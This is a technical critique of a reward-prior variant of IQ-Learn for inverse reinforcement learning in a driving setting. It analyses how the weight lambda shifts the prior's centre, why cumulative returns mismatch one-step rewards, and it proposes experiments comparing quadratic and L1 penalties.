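| $\lambda$ | Centre, as written | Precision, as written | Centre, $\lambda$ outside | Precision, $\lambda$ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 $R$ | 3 | 0.50 $R$ | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 $R$ | 3 | 0.67 $R$ | 3 |
| 1.5 | $R$ | 3 | 0.75 $R$ | 4 |
| 5 | 3.33 $R$ | 3 | 0.91 $R$ | 11 |

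The two forms agree only at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=5$, a designer who meant to keep the reward close to $R$ would instead pull it towards more than three times $R$. On this reading, the gridworld learner switched behaviour when the prior's centre had moved roughly half to two thirds of the way from zero to $R$. Larger rewards also make a soft-optimal driver more decisive, so raising $\lambda$ changes the assumed stakes of driving as well as its social character.

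Setting $\lambda=0$ in Koev's written loss turns the added term into $r^2$, so the total penalty is $\tfrac32r^2$ instead of the $\tfrac12r^2$ of standard IQ-Learn, which he says this setting recovers. The larger penalty lowers the fitted chance of waiting from 68% to 60% in a one-step choice where the expert waits 80% of the time. His code may differ from the formula, for example by skipping the term when $\lambda$ is zero. His list of settings omits $\lambda$ for the intersection runs, so the centre of the prior in the main experiment is unclear.

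### A return in place of a reward

$R$ also doesn't match the recovered reward $r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, because $r$ is the reward for one step, while Koev computes $R$ from cumulative returns, the discounted sums of individual and social reward along a recorded trajectory.

The first of his two reasons is that $Q$ measures long-run value, so he expects $r$ to have a similar scale and a return to match it better than a one-step score would. But the subtraction removes most of that scale. If we ignore the bonus for unpredictability, a driver who earns 1 at every step with $\gamma=0.99$ has a long-run value of 100, and $r$ is $100-99=1$.

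Using returns as rewards also makes the target give later rewards too much weight. If each return runs from the current step to the end of the episode, the reward at the tenth step is part of the return at each of the first ten steps. An agent that maximised the sum of these returns would count that reward ten times and the reward at the first step only once, so a bonus for arriving would be worth more the later the car arrived.

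The centre of the prior also depends on the data. The return for going at a particular moment depends on what the recorded driver did afterwards, and similar moments occur in the records of all three kinds of driver. A squared penalty pulls $r$ towards $\lambda$ times the average of those returns, so changing the mix of drivers would change the centre even if the designer and the angle stayed the same.

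Koev's second reason is that the penalty expresses a preference among the rewards that explain the data, rather than a belief that the true reward is $R$. A designer can legitimately want this, but the Gaussian can then no longer be read as a belief about the true reward.

The results don't fit the second reason very well either. If the added term had only chosen among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well, the three learners would have driven alike on unchanged roads. They drove very differently in the simulator where the demonstrations came from, so the term probably overrode part of the data. (Imperfect training of the neural network could also have contributed.)

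### The missing comparison of penalties

Koev's experiments show that a quadratic term with a designed centre can change how a learner drives, but not that the term needs to be quadratic, because he tried no L1 version and no version based on another $f$-divergence. He does discuss two other ways to use the target (shifting the reward inside IQ-Learn's main term and sampling high-scoring demonstrations more often), but these change where the target enters the method rather than the shape of the penalty.

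A proper comparison would keep the demonstrations, the network and the target fixed, and vary only the function applied to $r-R$. The candidates would include the square, the absolute value and the penalties that the KL and Hellinger divergences imply. $R$ would be a one-step score, and the weight would multiply the whole penalty. IQ-Learn's own squared term would have to be removed, because otherwise the absolute-value version would also contain a quadratic penalty. The same weight has different effects under different penalties, so each penalty would need its own sweep of weights, and the fair comparison would be between fits that explain held-out demonstrations equally well.

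The result would probably depend on how the target is wrong. Suppose a driver rates every state-action pair once with unit noise, and each penalty has the weight that minimises its average squared error:

| How the target differs from the true reward | Error with the quadratic penalty | Error with the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.5 at every pair | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| By 5 at one pair in twenty, and not at all elsewhere | 0.56 | 0.20 |

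The quadratic penalty is slightly better in the first case, and L1 is much better in the second. Choices carry less information than ratings, so the numbers would change in IRL, but an experiment should include both kinds of target. This is easy with synthetic drivers, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can alter the target, for example by leaving out ambulances.

Two controls would help to interpret the results. A quadratic penalty of the same strength centred on zero would separate the effect of the target from the effect of extra shrinkage. The second control is a target with its scores shuffled among the state-action pairs, like Langseth and colleagues' shuffled guesses. The learners should also drive on changed roads, as in Levine and colleagues' transfer tests, because rewards that look equally good at the original intersection can lead to different predictions elsewhere.
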